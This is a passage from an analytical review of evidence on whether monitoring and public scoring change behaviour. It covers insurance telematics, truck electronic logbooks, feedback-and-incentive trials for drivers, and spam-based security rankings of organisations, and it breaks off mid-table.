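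### A programme that stops after one period

Jin and Vasserman could estimate V₀ because the insurer they studied monitors customers only during their first six-month policy period. The same people then drive without the device, so their later claims show roughly what their claims would have been without monitoring.

The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, and the researchers could follow them for 1.86 years on average. Every policy had one driver and one car, so the buyer was also the driver. The insurer supplied the data under an agreement that publication would not depend on the results.

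New customers learned which habits the device tracked (high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking) but not how the insurer used them to set prices. Drivers who signed up got an average discount of 4.6% on their first premium. The device could beep when someone drove badly, and the insurer sent reminders by text message. At renewal, monitored drivers received an extra discount of 7% on average, which largely lasted as long as they stayed with the company.

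Twenty-seven percent of the drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Nearly all of them quit during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and charged no penalty for leaving. Jin and Vasserman count these drivers as unmonitored because they had in effect reversed their decision to sign up, so the "volunteers" in the results are the drivers who finished. Claims among those who quit were only 4% below those of customers who had never signed up.

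The outcome is the number of liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident involving someone else. Jin and Vasserman left out the cost of each claim because a few very expensive claims would dominate the comparison.

### The difference-in-differences estimate

Comparing volunteers' claims before and after monitoring ended would mislead if claims were changing for everyone, for example because of the weather. A difference-in-differences design deals with this by subtracting the change among unmonitored drivers over the same time. Before any adjustment for the kinds of people in each group, Jin and Vasserman's estimates imply these averages:

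| Liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First period | Later periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, monitored in the first period only | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Other drivers | 45 | 44 | −1 |

When monitoring ended, claims per 1,000 drivers rose by 7 among volunteers and fell by 1 among other drivers. The end of monitoring was therefore associated with 8 extra claims per 1,000 volunteers. This study tests whether harm returns when a treatment stops, rather than whether it falls when a treatment begins, as most studies of this type do.

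A regression makes the same subtraction while adjusting for other differences between drivers:

Cᵢₜ = α + τmᵢ + ωPostₜ + θ(mᵢ × Postₜ) + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Driver i makes Cᵢₜ claims in period t. The variable mᵢ is 1 for volunteers and 0 for everyone else, and Postₜ is 0 in the first period and 1 afterwards. The baseline α is the claim rate of non-volunteers in the first period, τ is how much the volunteers' rate differs from it in that period, and ω is the change over time that both groups share. The extra change among volunteers once monitoring ends is θ, which measures the incentive effect. Finally, xᵢₜ contains the characteristics the insurer uses in pricing, along with the state and the date, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

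In the unadjusted figures, α is 45, τ is −13, ω is −1 and θ is 8, so the volunteers' later rate is 45 − 13 − 1 + 8 = 39. With all the adjustments, θ is 9 per 1,000. The volunteers made 23% fewer claims during the monitored period than afterwards.

The paper's headline figure is 30%, which adjusts for partial monitoring. The device was typically in the car for only 142 days of a roughly 182-day period, or 78% of it. Dividing 23% by 78% gives 29.5%, the estimated reduction for a driver monitored throughout the period. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary for general readers from NBER, which issued the paper, blurs this distinction by giving 30% as the drop in claims during the monitoring period.

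### How much of the gap monitoring explains

In the first period, volunteers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than otherwise similar drivers. The gap shrank by 9 claims when monitoring ended, so Jin and Vasserman attribute 9/14, or 64%, of it to the incentive effect and the other 5 claims to selection.

If the unmonitored drivers' claims are set at 100, the volunteers' claims would have been about 89 without monitoring and were about 68 with it. If the volunteers had been monitored for the whole six months, their claims would have fallen to about 63 and the incentive effect's share would have risen to about 70%. Combining the paper's two headline figures, 30% and 64%, gives 86 without monitoring and 60 with it, but this mixes two measures, because the 30% assumes a fully monitored period and the 64% does not.

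The selection effect is less certain than this calculation makes it look. Figures of 100 and 89 mean that volunteers would be 11% safer than comparable drivers even without monitoring. Jin and Vasserman's estimates are higher, at 17% from a rough calculation and 21% from an economic model fitted to three Midwestern states. If the true figure is 21% and monitoring still cut claims by 23%, the volunteers' figure would be 79 without monitoring and 61 with it, and monitoring would explain slightly less than half of the gap. The 9 and the 14 are also subject to sampling error, each with a standard error of about 1. It is therefore safer to say that monitoring explains around half to two-thirds of the gap than to say 64%.

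The scores also predicted claims after monitoring ended. In the following period, the fifth of volunteers with the best scores made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores made about 40% more. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims. The volunteers had been driving unusually carefully while they earned those scores, but the scores still reflected lasting differences between them. The programme therefore predicted harm and reduced it, which is what buyers want from a rating.

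### What could make the estimate wrong

The method assumes that, without monitoring, volunteers' claims would have changed over time in the same way as everyone else's (parallel trends). Researchers usually check this by comparing the two groups' trends before treatment. Jin and Vasserman couldn't, because monitoring began as soon as a customer joined and there was no earlier claims data. Instead, they repeated the calculation on later periods, when nobody had a device. If volunteers' claims tended to rise faster for some other reason, a false effect should have appeared there too. In these three placebo tests, the estimates were between −1 and 0 claims per 1,000, and none was statistically significant.

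These tests can't rule out that something other than monitoring lowered claims only in the first six months. For example, some people may have signed up because they expected to drive little for a while, perhaps while recovering from an operation. Their claims would have risen afterwards with or without a device, and the estimate would wrongly count the difference as an effect of monitoring. However, some customers had the device for less of the period than others, mostly because of faulty devices and postal delays. An analysis that uses this variation gives almost the same estimate, a reduction of 29.6% for a fully monitored period, which makes this explanation less likely.

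The main analysis covers only customers who stayed for three periods. This excludes 46% of the data, because some customers left the insurer and others joined too late to be followed that long. Drivers who make a claim face a surcharge of 10% to 50% at renewal, so those who leave may well differ from those who stay. If this happened differently among monitored and unmonitored drivers, it would distort the estimate, and the direction of the error isn't obvious. Few drivers seem to have given up monitoring because they had crashed, since only 13 of more than 10,000 claims among monitored drivers fell within a week of the driver dropping out. The estimated effect was larger when the analysis included everyone who started the programme and adjusted for how long the device was in the car.

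Some drivers may also have learned lasting safer habits from being monitored. Their later claims would then be lower than if they had never been monitored, so the method would count part of monitoring's benefit as selection. Jin and Vasserman used drivers' past speeding records to test for such learning and found no clear sign of it.

Claims are an imperfect measure of crashes because drivers settle some accidents privately. Focusing on liability claims helps, since the other party usually wants to be paid, whereas a driver who hits a wall can choose not to report it. Jin, who wrote the paper with Vasserman, has since questioned whether this is enough. *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023) argues that changes in claims may reflect how often people use their insurance more than how often they crash, and includes the earlier paper among the studies this affects.

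Jin studied phone data from a ride-hailing company's drivers. Handheld phone use made accidents more likely, but drivers did not cut back when changes in state rules reduced their insurance coverage, and they barely cut back in the rain, when using a phone was more dangerous. The company then sent a single text warning to a random selection of the heaviest phone users. Their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still down 15% after a month. Jin concludes that drivers mostly don't think about the risk until someone draws their attention to it.

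This weakens the case that money alone makes people drive carefully, but it casts less doubt on the finding that monitoring works. A device that beeps when a driver brakes hard prompts the attention that Jin's drivers lacked. Jin and Vasserman acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched, and their "incentive effect" includes both. A program that offered the discount without the beeps and reminders might have a smaller effect.

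The estimate also applies only to people who volunteered. Those who declined may be less able or willing to change how they drive, so Jin and Vasserman expect a smaller effect across all drivers. Compulsory monitoring and randomised trials can test this directly.

### Changes in driving behaviour

Soleymanian and colleagues used daily records of mileage, hard braking and an overall driving score rather than insurance claims. The insurer they studied monitored new customers in 15 states for up to 26 weeks and gave them a permanent discount that averaged 12%. It never raised anyone's premium for bad driving.

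Selection was a problem even within the monitored group, because more than a third of participants removed the device early. About 15% did so in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer updated their discount. Some of those who left were poor drivers, and their departure would have raised the group's average even if nobody had improved. In a comparison across drivers, adjusted for age and sex, the score rose by 5.7 points by week 26. Comparing each driver only with his or her own first week reduced the rise to 4.6 points. About a fifth of the apparent improvement therefore came from changes in who was still taking part.

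The difference was larger for hard brakes. The average among drivers still in the programme fell from 5.5 a day to fewer than 3, but comparing each driver with their own first week gave a fall of only 0.61 a day. Soleymanian and colleagues report the improvement as 21%, which would imply a starting level nearer 3 than 5.5. They found no change in mileage, and suggest that braking more gently is little trouble for a driver, whereas driving less means giving up trips.

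More than half of the rise in the driving score had happened by the second week. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because even the first week was monitored. The study understates the effect if people began to drive carefully as soon as they plugged in the device, but it could overstate the effect if they were still getting used to a new car or learning what made the device beep. There is no unmonitored group to compare them with, because the insurer had no driving data on people who declined.

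The study found more improvement in states with "no-fault" insurance, where premiums are typically higher, so the same percentage discount is worth more. This fits the idea that money matters, although those states may differ in other ways. The draft said that economic incentives "lead to" greater improvements, but the abstract of the published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, more accurately says that they "correlate with" them.

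The 21% fall in hard brakes may not have cut crashes by the same percentage. Soleymanian and colleagues cite evidence that hard braking is associated with a higher risk of accidents, but they had no claims data to test whether less hard braking meant fewer crashes. In Jin's data, a 1% increase in phone use per mile was associated with 0.06% more accidents per mile. At that rate, the 15% fall in phone use after the text message would prevent about 0.9% of accidents.

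Insurers that offer coaching through an app have a similar problem, because the customers who open it most often may already care about driving well. Cevolini (2025) therefore separated users by driving ability when looking for a link between app use and better driving.

### Fatal accidents after insurers introduced monitoring

Selection matters less if researchers count the accidents of everyone in a state. When a careful driver moves from an ordinary policy to a monitored one, the state's total stays the same unless the driver becomes safer. Reimers and Shiller (2018) took this approach in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, comparing changes in the number of vehicles involved in fatal accidents across states from 1994 to 2014. Insurers introduced monitoring in different states at different times. Progressive, the first in most of them, went from 6 states in 2008 to 43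 in 2012.

Each additional insurer that offered monitoring was associated with a 1.6% fall in fatal accidents. The average state had 2.88 monitoring programmes in 2014, which implies a total reduction of about 4.6%. Surveys suggested that 9% of drivers were enrolled, so Reimers and Shiller concluded that monitoring had cut those drivers' risk of a fatal accident by about 50%.

Reimers and Shiller also checked whether something else in those states, such as better road lighting, could explain the result. Better lighting in Alabama should make the roads there safer for everyone, whereas monitoring should make Alabama drivers safer even in Texas. They therefore used the state where each vehicle was registered as well as the state where the accident happened, and still found a reduction in the first few years after insurers introduced monitoring. The reduction faded after about three years, which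 they attribute to short monitoring periods that rewarded temporary effort without creating lasting habits.

The 50% is hard to believe. It is about twice the 23% fall that Jin and Vasserman measured in claims, although serious accidents could respond more strongly than minor ones. Many of the enrolled 9% would also have finished monitoring and kept their discount, so the reduction among those who still had a device would have to exceed 50%. Jin and Vasserman cite an industry estimate that monitoring had less than 4% of the market in 2014. With 4% enrolled, the same calculation would give a reduction of 115%. A figure above 100% is technically possible, because preventing a collision also spares the other vehicle, but it is a sign that something is wrong.

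Incorrect start dates for monitoring may be part of the problem. Jin and Vasserman report that *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (Reimers and Shiller, 2019) dates their insurer's programme up to four years too early in some states, largely because the company ran trials before the full launch. If so, few of that insurer's customers could have signed up in some of the years with the biggest apparent benefit. Reimers and Shiller's study provides some evidence that monitoring reduces serious accidents, but its estimate of the size of the effect shouldn't carry much weight.

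### Why few drivers volunteer

Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed monitoring at the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied. In theory, many more should have, through a process economists call unravelling. If the safest drivers prove that they are safe, those who remain unmonitored look riskier and their premiums should rise. The safest of the remaining drivers then have a reason to sign up, and so on until almost everyone has.

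Jin and Vasserman's model suggests why it didn't happen. The average driver would have to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring, which may reflect a dislike of being tracked, the effort of driving carefully or inconvenience. Riskier drivers dislike monitoring more, which strengthens the selection effect. The insurer also can't put much pressure on drivers who decline, because they can move to a competitor. In the model, the most profitable surcharge for unmonitored drivers is 2.7%, and in practice the insurer charged none.

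Take-up remains modest by some measures. *Mitigating moral hazard with usage-based insurance* (2024), a theoretical paper, puts market shares in the single digits, though ScienceBlog's *Car Insurance Apps That Monitor Driving Cut Speeding by 13%* reports nearly 40 million Americans enrolled. When take-up is low, even a large effect on each volunteer has only a small effect on total claims. If 15% of customers take part and each makes 23% fewer claims for six months, total claims fall by no more than about 3.5% over those months, and the benefit disappears when monitoring ends.

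Low take-up also affects who should own the scores. Jin and Vasserman used their model to predict what would happen if the insurer had to share its monitoring data with competitors. Competitors could then offer lower prices to the drivers the insurer had found to be safe, so the insurer would earn less from paying them to take part. It would then offer smaller sign-up discounts, and fewer people would sign up.

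| | Discount for signing up | Monitored share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Most profitable prices, data kept private | 22.1% | 4.4% |
| Most profitable prices, data shared | 8.3% | 3.4% |

With sharing, the predicted share of drivers monitored is 3.4%, which is below the 4.4% that the insurer could reach by setting better prices but slightly above the actual 3.0%. The model also assumes that competitors don't start their own programmes, although many American insurers now run one. It does show a real drawback of making scores public when they depend on data that people can refuse to give. A rater that can observe companies without their permission, as Bitsight does, doesn't need to pay them to take part.

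## Testing whether monitoring reduces crashes

Most studies of driver monitoring measure how people drive rather than how often they crash. A driver who brakes hard less often gets a better score, but will crash less only if the new habits that reduced hard braking, such as leaving more distance to the car ahead, also prevent crashes. Drivers may also become less careful in ways the device doesn't record. If it counts hard brakes but not phone use, someone who reads messages while driving but brakes gently will score well.

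Even a study that counts crashes can mislead if the drivers chose to be monitored. Researchers can avoid this by studying a rule that makes monitoring compulsory, or by randomly assigning drivers to be monitored. A compulsory rule also covers drivers who would have refused, but it leaves no unmonitored group, so researchers have to use drivers for whom the rule changed nothing as the comparison.

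### Electronic logbooks for truck drivers

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working window, and then must take 10 hours off. The limits are meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large-truck crashes involve fatigue. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify.

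On December 18, 2017, the US government began requiring electronic logging devices, which record when a truck is moving, in nearly all heavy trucks. It began strict enforcement on April 1, 2018. The Department of Transportation had forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

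Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested that forecast in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate hardly affected them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

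The mandate achieved its immediate aim. Carriers with one truck, mostly drivers who own it, had 43% fewer violations of the driving-hour limits, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to large ones, and may have risen.

The researchers had described an earlier version of the work in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which gives simpler comparisons of roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018:

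| Carrier | Weekly unsafe-driving violations | Weekly crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Roughly the same pattern |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

For single-truck carriers, unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since violations also rose by 6.5% among large carriers. Relative to large carriers, the rise was about 35% (1.434 / 1.065), and the published estimate is lower, at 26%. More police attention to speeding in general can't easily explain the larger rise among single-truck carriers, because it should have affected large carriers too.

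Press accounts of the crash results differ. The university announced the early version of the paper under the headline *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, while the trade magazine Overdrive reported that crash rates were flat. The raw totals can support either account. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* gives 1,717 truck crashes a week before the mandate, 1,912 (11% more) during light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter weather probably explains part of the rise. The published paper's wording, that small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen, is the safest summary.

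The study also can't rule out a small benefit. The official forecast is 35 fewer crashes a week, about 2% of the 1,717, and ordinary variation could easily hide a change that small. However, most of the benefit should have gone to small carriers, whose compliance improved the most, and it was their crashes that did not fall. The researchers had crash counts rather than crashes per mile, so they adjusted for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers. Neither adjustment changed the conclusion.

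### Why compliance did not bring fewer crashes

Scott and his co-authors think drivers sped up to fit their work into the hours the device allowed. Most long-distance truck drivers are paid by the mile, so a strict limit on hours cuts their income unless they drive faster. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, has to average 60 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours.

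Waiting to load or unload at warehouses makes this worse because it uses up the 14-hour window, usually without pay. In FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, Scott said that some drivers had predicted they would be "racing against the clock". The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) reports older estimates that 33% to 43% of drivers hauling produce or refrigerated goods out of Florida would have had to break the speed limit to meet their schedules if they obeyed the limits on hours.

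Less fatigue and more speeding would be a bad trade if speeding causes more crashes than fatigue does. A government investigation of 967 truck crashes, published in 2006, linked 13% of the trucks involved to driver fatigue and 22.9% to driving too fast for the conditions. Investigators recorded the factors they judged to be present, which did not necessarily cause the crash. The National Academies followed 1,365 carriers over 14 years and found that unsafe-driving violations were more closely associated with crashes than hours-rule violations were.

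The devices also miss some of the fatigue they are supposed to prevent, because they automatically record driving but not loading or waiting, which drivers can still log as time off. One study that the National Academies reviewed used instruments in trucks to record drivers at work. It found that errors increased with total hours worked, including hours spent on tasks other than driving.

The early version of the paper, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, gave another possible reason why crashes didn't fall. A driver who crashes after exceeding the legal hours faces serious liability, so drivers who broke the limits may already have been "extra cautious". If so, ending those extra hours removed less risk than the regulator expected. This wouldn't explain why unsafe-driving violations rose.

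About five years after the logging mandate, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration declined to comment on the record to FreightWaves about the mandate's effect. The regulator's data showed that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023. Its review of the 2020 loosening of the hours rules found no significant difference in crash or fatality rates. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the agency warned the pandemic and the logging mandate itself could have distorted the comparison.

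*Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (Elking, 2022) also used a difference-in-differences design, with road deaths as the outcome, and found that the mandate did not reduce deaths and may have increased them. National totals are much weaker evidence of the mandate's effect. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports that deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, but the mandate was in force throughout that period.

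### Randomised trials of feedback and payment

Under the logging mandate, drivers faced penalties for breaking one rule. Insurers' apps usually combine feedback with a financial reward, and researchers can measure the effect of each by randomly assigning drivers to receive them.

Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, ran a trial with 2,020 customers of the American insurer Progressive. All already had the insurer's monitoring app, which recorded handheld phone use but did not yet use it to set premiums. The company randomly assigned them to six groups for seven weeks. The control group received neither feedback nor money. Feedback was a weekly message comparing the driver's phone use with that of similar customers. To earn payments, drivers had to do better than the typical customer, and the full amount went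 only to those in the best tenth.

| Treatment | Change in handheld phone use, in seconds per hour of driving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 | −51 to +6 |
| Up to $50 at the end, no feedback | −18 | −46 to +10 |
| Feedback and up to $50 at the end | −38 | −69 to −8 |
| Feedback and up to $50 in weekly payments | −56 | −87 to −26 |
| Feedback and up to $100 in weekly payments | −42 | −72 to −13 |

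In the groups with weekly payments, the messages told drivers to expect the money and then showed how much they had lost by using their phones. The best result was a 21% fall in phone use, from roughly 264 seconds an hour to 208. It cost an average of $26 per driver, and doubling the payments did not help.

The trial provides good evidence that feedback and money together reduce phone use, but not that both are necessary. Delgado and his co-authors conclude that neither worked alone, but each may have had a small effect that the trial couldn't detect, since the intervals include reductions of more than 40 seconds. The combined treatments also weren't significantly better than the single ones.

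The quarter of drivers who used their phones most showed no improvement, although they presumably had the most risk to reduce. None of the treatments changed hard braking or hard acceleration, so using their phones less did not make people drive more gently.

*The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021) reports a smaller trial, led by Mark Stevenson, of 174 drivers over 28 weeks. One group received weekly text messages about their driving, a second received the messages and lost money for risky driving, and a control group received neither. Neither treatment significantly reduced any of the main outcomes, which were the chances of speeding, hard braking and hard acceleration on a trip. The second group's combined driving score did improve by a statistically significant 2.6 points out of 100, so looking only at the score would make that treatment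 seem clearly effective.

A larger trial had better results. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) covers 1,449 drivers recruited through social media. After a six-week baseline, three groups received weekly feedback for 12 weeks and could earn up to $100 for safe driving overall. A fourth group was monitored without feedback or payment. Compared with that group, the treated drivers reduced speeding by 11–13%, hard braking by 16–21% and rapid acceleration by 16–25%, but they didn't reduce handheld phone use, the fourth behaviour covered by the feedback. Asking drivers to concentrate on one weakness at a time brought no clear extra benefit.

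None of these three trials measured crashes, and all were much too small to detect a change in them. In the American claims data described earlier, unmonitored drivers made 45 liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months. At that rate, Delgado's control group of 333 drivers would make about four claims in seven weeks, and a 21% reduction would prevent less than one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in claims, a trial would need about 15,000 drivers for six months.

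Delgado and colleagues calculate that their best treatment could prevent up to a billion hours of distracted driving a year if every American driver received it. The arithmetic is right, but only 12% of the customers they invited joined the trial, and those who didn't join might respond less. The effect on crashes could also be small, since accidents would fall by only about 1.3% at the rate Jin found among ride-hailing drivers.

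*FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan to measure crashes directly. The researchers intend to enrol 3,610 Australians aged 18 to 20 in their first year with a licence, a group with an unusually high crash risk. After four weeks of silent monitoring, half the drivers will receive scores and a virtual account holding 120 Australian dollars. They will lose 24 dollars for each month they miss a personal target, which gets stricter as they improve. The main outcome is police-reported crashes over the following 24 weeks.

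*FEEDBACK Trial* (2025), a notice from the Shire of Goomalling, a local council in Western Australia, described the trial as still under way in January 2025. Even this trial may miss a worthwhile effect. If 5% of the untreated drivers have a crash, it will have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 37% in that rate, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall.

### Cameras and coaching at work

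Employers can do more than insurers because they can call a driver in to discuss what happened. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes a Virginia Tech study of oil and gas workers who drove pickup trucks. A supplier first installed recording devices without the drivers' knowledge. Once the company revealed the devices and began coaching, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%.

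The secret baseline recorded how people drove before they knew anyone was watching, which insurance studies usually can't measure. But the reported figures compare the same crew before and after, so a change in routes or workload could account for some of the improvement. The figures also combine the effect of coaching with the effect of discovering the device.

In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (2017), Bell and colleagues monitored 315 vehicles at two companies for about two years. They compared feedback from warning lights in the cab with coaching by supervisors who used videos of the driving. NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety institute, cites the study and concludes that monitoring can reduce risky driving when employers pair it with such coaching.

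Hickman and Hanowski (2011), in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors*, found significantly fewer safety-related events per 10,000 miles in both a long-haul and a short-haul fleet. Researchers count these events because they are far more common than crashes. However, NIOSH still lists it as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash. The European claims data described earlier suggest that they are, but a correlation across drivers doesn't prove that teaching a driver to brake gently prevents crashes.

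### After the feedback stops

In Delgado and colleagues' trial, the app kept recording drivers for an average of 40 days after the messages and payments ended. During that time, none of the treatment groups still used their phones significantly less than the control group. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety trial, the improvements lasted through six weeks of follow-up. Its treatment ran for 12 weeks rather than seven and targeted different behaviours. The researchers think drivers had formed habits that no longer depended on the money. However, six weeks is too short to know whether those habits lasted, and the drivers still had the app on their phones.

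Stevenson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mortimer in which drivers improved while they were paid, but became worse than they had been at the start once the payments stopped. Their own trial therefore keeps monitoring drivers for four weeks after the payments end. The insurance claims that rose again after six months of monitoring also suggest that much of the benefit is temporary. A company that wants lasting improvement should plan to keep the feedback and rewards going.

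### Which features go with real reductions

Feedback combined with financial incentives has the best experimental support. In the two larger trials, it reduced speeding, hard braking or phone use by roughly 11–21%. Feedback alone is less reliable. It had no clear effect in Delgado's trial or Stevenson's, although a text warning worked on the ride-hailing drivers in Jin's study. That warning came from the company that supplied their work, which may have made it more persuasive. Coaching was associated with the largest improvements, of 50–60%, but these figures come from a before-and-after comparison in one workforce and aren't directly comparable with the results of randomised trials.

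Measuring more kinds of behaviour makes it harder for drivers to improve on one and get worse on another. But narrow measurement doesn't always make unmeasured behaviour worse. Delgado's drivers were paid only to put down their phones, and their braking and acceleration didn't get worse. They had nothing to gain from driving more aggressively, whereas truck drivers could win back lost income by speeding. The risk of a narrow measure therefore depends on whether people can use other dangerous behaviour to make up for what they lose by complying.

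Jin and Vasserman found the only sizeable fall in crash claims among these programmes, in a voluntary insurance scheme that tracked several driving habits and combined feedback with a discount. The trucking mandate tracked only driving hours, left drivers paid by the mile, and produced no measurable fall in crashes. This contrast suggests that monitoring works better when it measures several habits and its rewards don't conflict with the driver's income, but the two programmes also covered different people, and only the insurance scheme let them refuse.

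## Testing whether a public score changes a company's security

An outside rater can score companies without their help, so researchers can score every company the same way and vary only who sees the result. Groups that included Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas at Austin have done this three times, each time with a score based mainly on how much spam a company sent.

Most spam comes from computers that criminals have hijacked, so a company that sends a lot of it probably has infected machines or stolen email accounts. The project's grant summary, reproduced by Grantome, compares spam to a sneeze, which indicates disease. The company often doesn't know about the problem, because companies filter incoming spam but seldom check their outgoing mail. Blocklists, which other organisations use to reject spam, record the addresses that send it.

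### Naming the worst senders in four countries

*Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2012) describes the first experiment. In May 2011 the researchers launched SpamRankings.net, a website that each month named the ten organisations in a country that sent the most spam. It covered the United States from May, Canada from June, and Belgium and Turkey from July. They also collected the same data, without publishing it, for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran, each of which roughly matched one of the ranked countries in population and spam. The sample was 1,718 networks, each a group of internet addresses belonging to one organisation.

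This was a quasi-experiment, because the researchers did not choose the ranked countries at random. They picked places where they had the contacts to get publicity. Spam fell in all eight countries:

| Country with a public ranking | Fall in monthly spam | Comparison country | Fall in monthly spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
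| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |
| Average | 55% | Average | 46% |

The average change in spam differed by only nine percentage points between the ranked countries and the comparison countries, and by less than four when Turkey and Iran are excluded. Without the comparison countries, the rankings would have seemed to cut spam by more than half. Belgium did worse than the Netherlands. In Indonesia, the largest sender accounted for an average of 83% of the country's spam, so the comparison with the United States depends heavily on one network.

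The published effect comes from a regression that compares networks within each pair of countries and adjusts for their initial spam volume and number of addresses. The estimated reduction is 17,757 messages a month per network, or 15.9% of the 111,899 that the average network in the ranked countries had been sending.

That figure depends heavily on the adjustments for starting spam and network size. Without them, the estimate was 103,197 messages, almost six times as large. The researchers also ran a version using the logarithm of spam, so that a few huge senders would count for less, and took its result as confirmation. Taken literally, its coefficient of −2.82 means a fall of 94%, which is hard to believe when the raw figures differ so little. The study is reasonable evidence that the rankings reduced spam, but not that they reduced it by 16%.

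The effect did not clearly grow with time, although the paper suggests it did. The estimated reduction rose from about 15,000 messages in the first month to 37,000 in the fifth, then dropped to 13,000 in the seventh.

Networks that sent more spam at the start reduced it more. *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?* (Tang and Whinston, 2020), the later journal article on the experiment, found that organisations on the public list cut their spam more than others in the same country, although the unlisted ones improved too. Lower-ranked organisations on the list responded more. If "lower" means nearer tenth place, this may be because they needed to do less to get off the list.

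### Private reports compared with public ones

The website supplied information and publicity at the same time, so it could not show which one companies responded to. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of 7,919 American organisations that separated the two.

*Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a University of Texas article by Brooks, describes how researchers sorted organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One organisation in each group received no report. Another received a private email with its spam volume, some of the addresses responsible and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report, which added that anyone could look up its results on a public website. The researchers then followed all the organisations for six months.

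The private reports had no effect. Among organisations with public reports, the 25% that had sent the most spam cut it by a third, while smaller senders did not respond. Whinston thought they sent too little spam to worry about it.

A few companies send most of the spam, so the total can fall a lot even if only the worst quarter respond to their scores. If that quarter sent 90% of the spam and cut its output by a third, the total would fall by 30%. The result is less encouraging for a rater that wants every company to improve, since three-quarters of them apparently ignored their public scores.

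He and his colleagues looked for effects that differed between kinds of organisation, partly with machine learning. Such searches can turn up a subgroup that did well by chance. An effect among the heaviest senders is plausible, though, because they had the most to be embarrassed about and the most spam to remove, and SpamRankings.net had already produced a similar pattern.

*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) provides more recent evidence on private reports. An external scan of 129 organisations found 475 security faults. In March 2026 the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of the organisations, with advice on what to fix. Eight months later about half of the serious faults were gone, at the same rate whether or not an organisation had received a report.

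With so few organisations, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. A trade newspaper also published an anonymised summary of the findings in April, which may have prompted some organisations that had received no report to fix faults. But the study does show that a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a rater that had written to all 129 organisations could have claimed credit for fixing half the faults.

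In many other trials, researchers have privately told organisations about security flaws. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) describes the results as inconclusive in many areas. Private warnings may therefore work for some problems, even though they failed in these two studies.

### The trial in six Asian economies

The third experiment covered 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, the 2020 conference version by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The researchers scored each firm on the spam it sent and the phishing websites it hosted, using two sources for each. Phishing websites imitate a bank or other business to steal passwords. Half the firms, chosen at random, received emails in July,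 September and November 2017 with their results, their ranking and a link to cybeRatings, a public website where others could look them up. The other half received nothing.

Of the 631 firms assigned to receive emails, 565 received at least one, and the analysis compares these with their matched control firms. About two in five opened an email, and about one in seven visited the website. The estimated effects below include every firm that received an email, whether or not it opened one. They are converted from logarithms and are rough, especially for phishing, where most firms had no phishing sites.

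| Outcome | All firms | Firms that already had the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, first blocklist | −13% | −35% |
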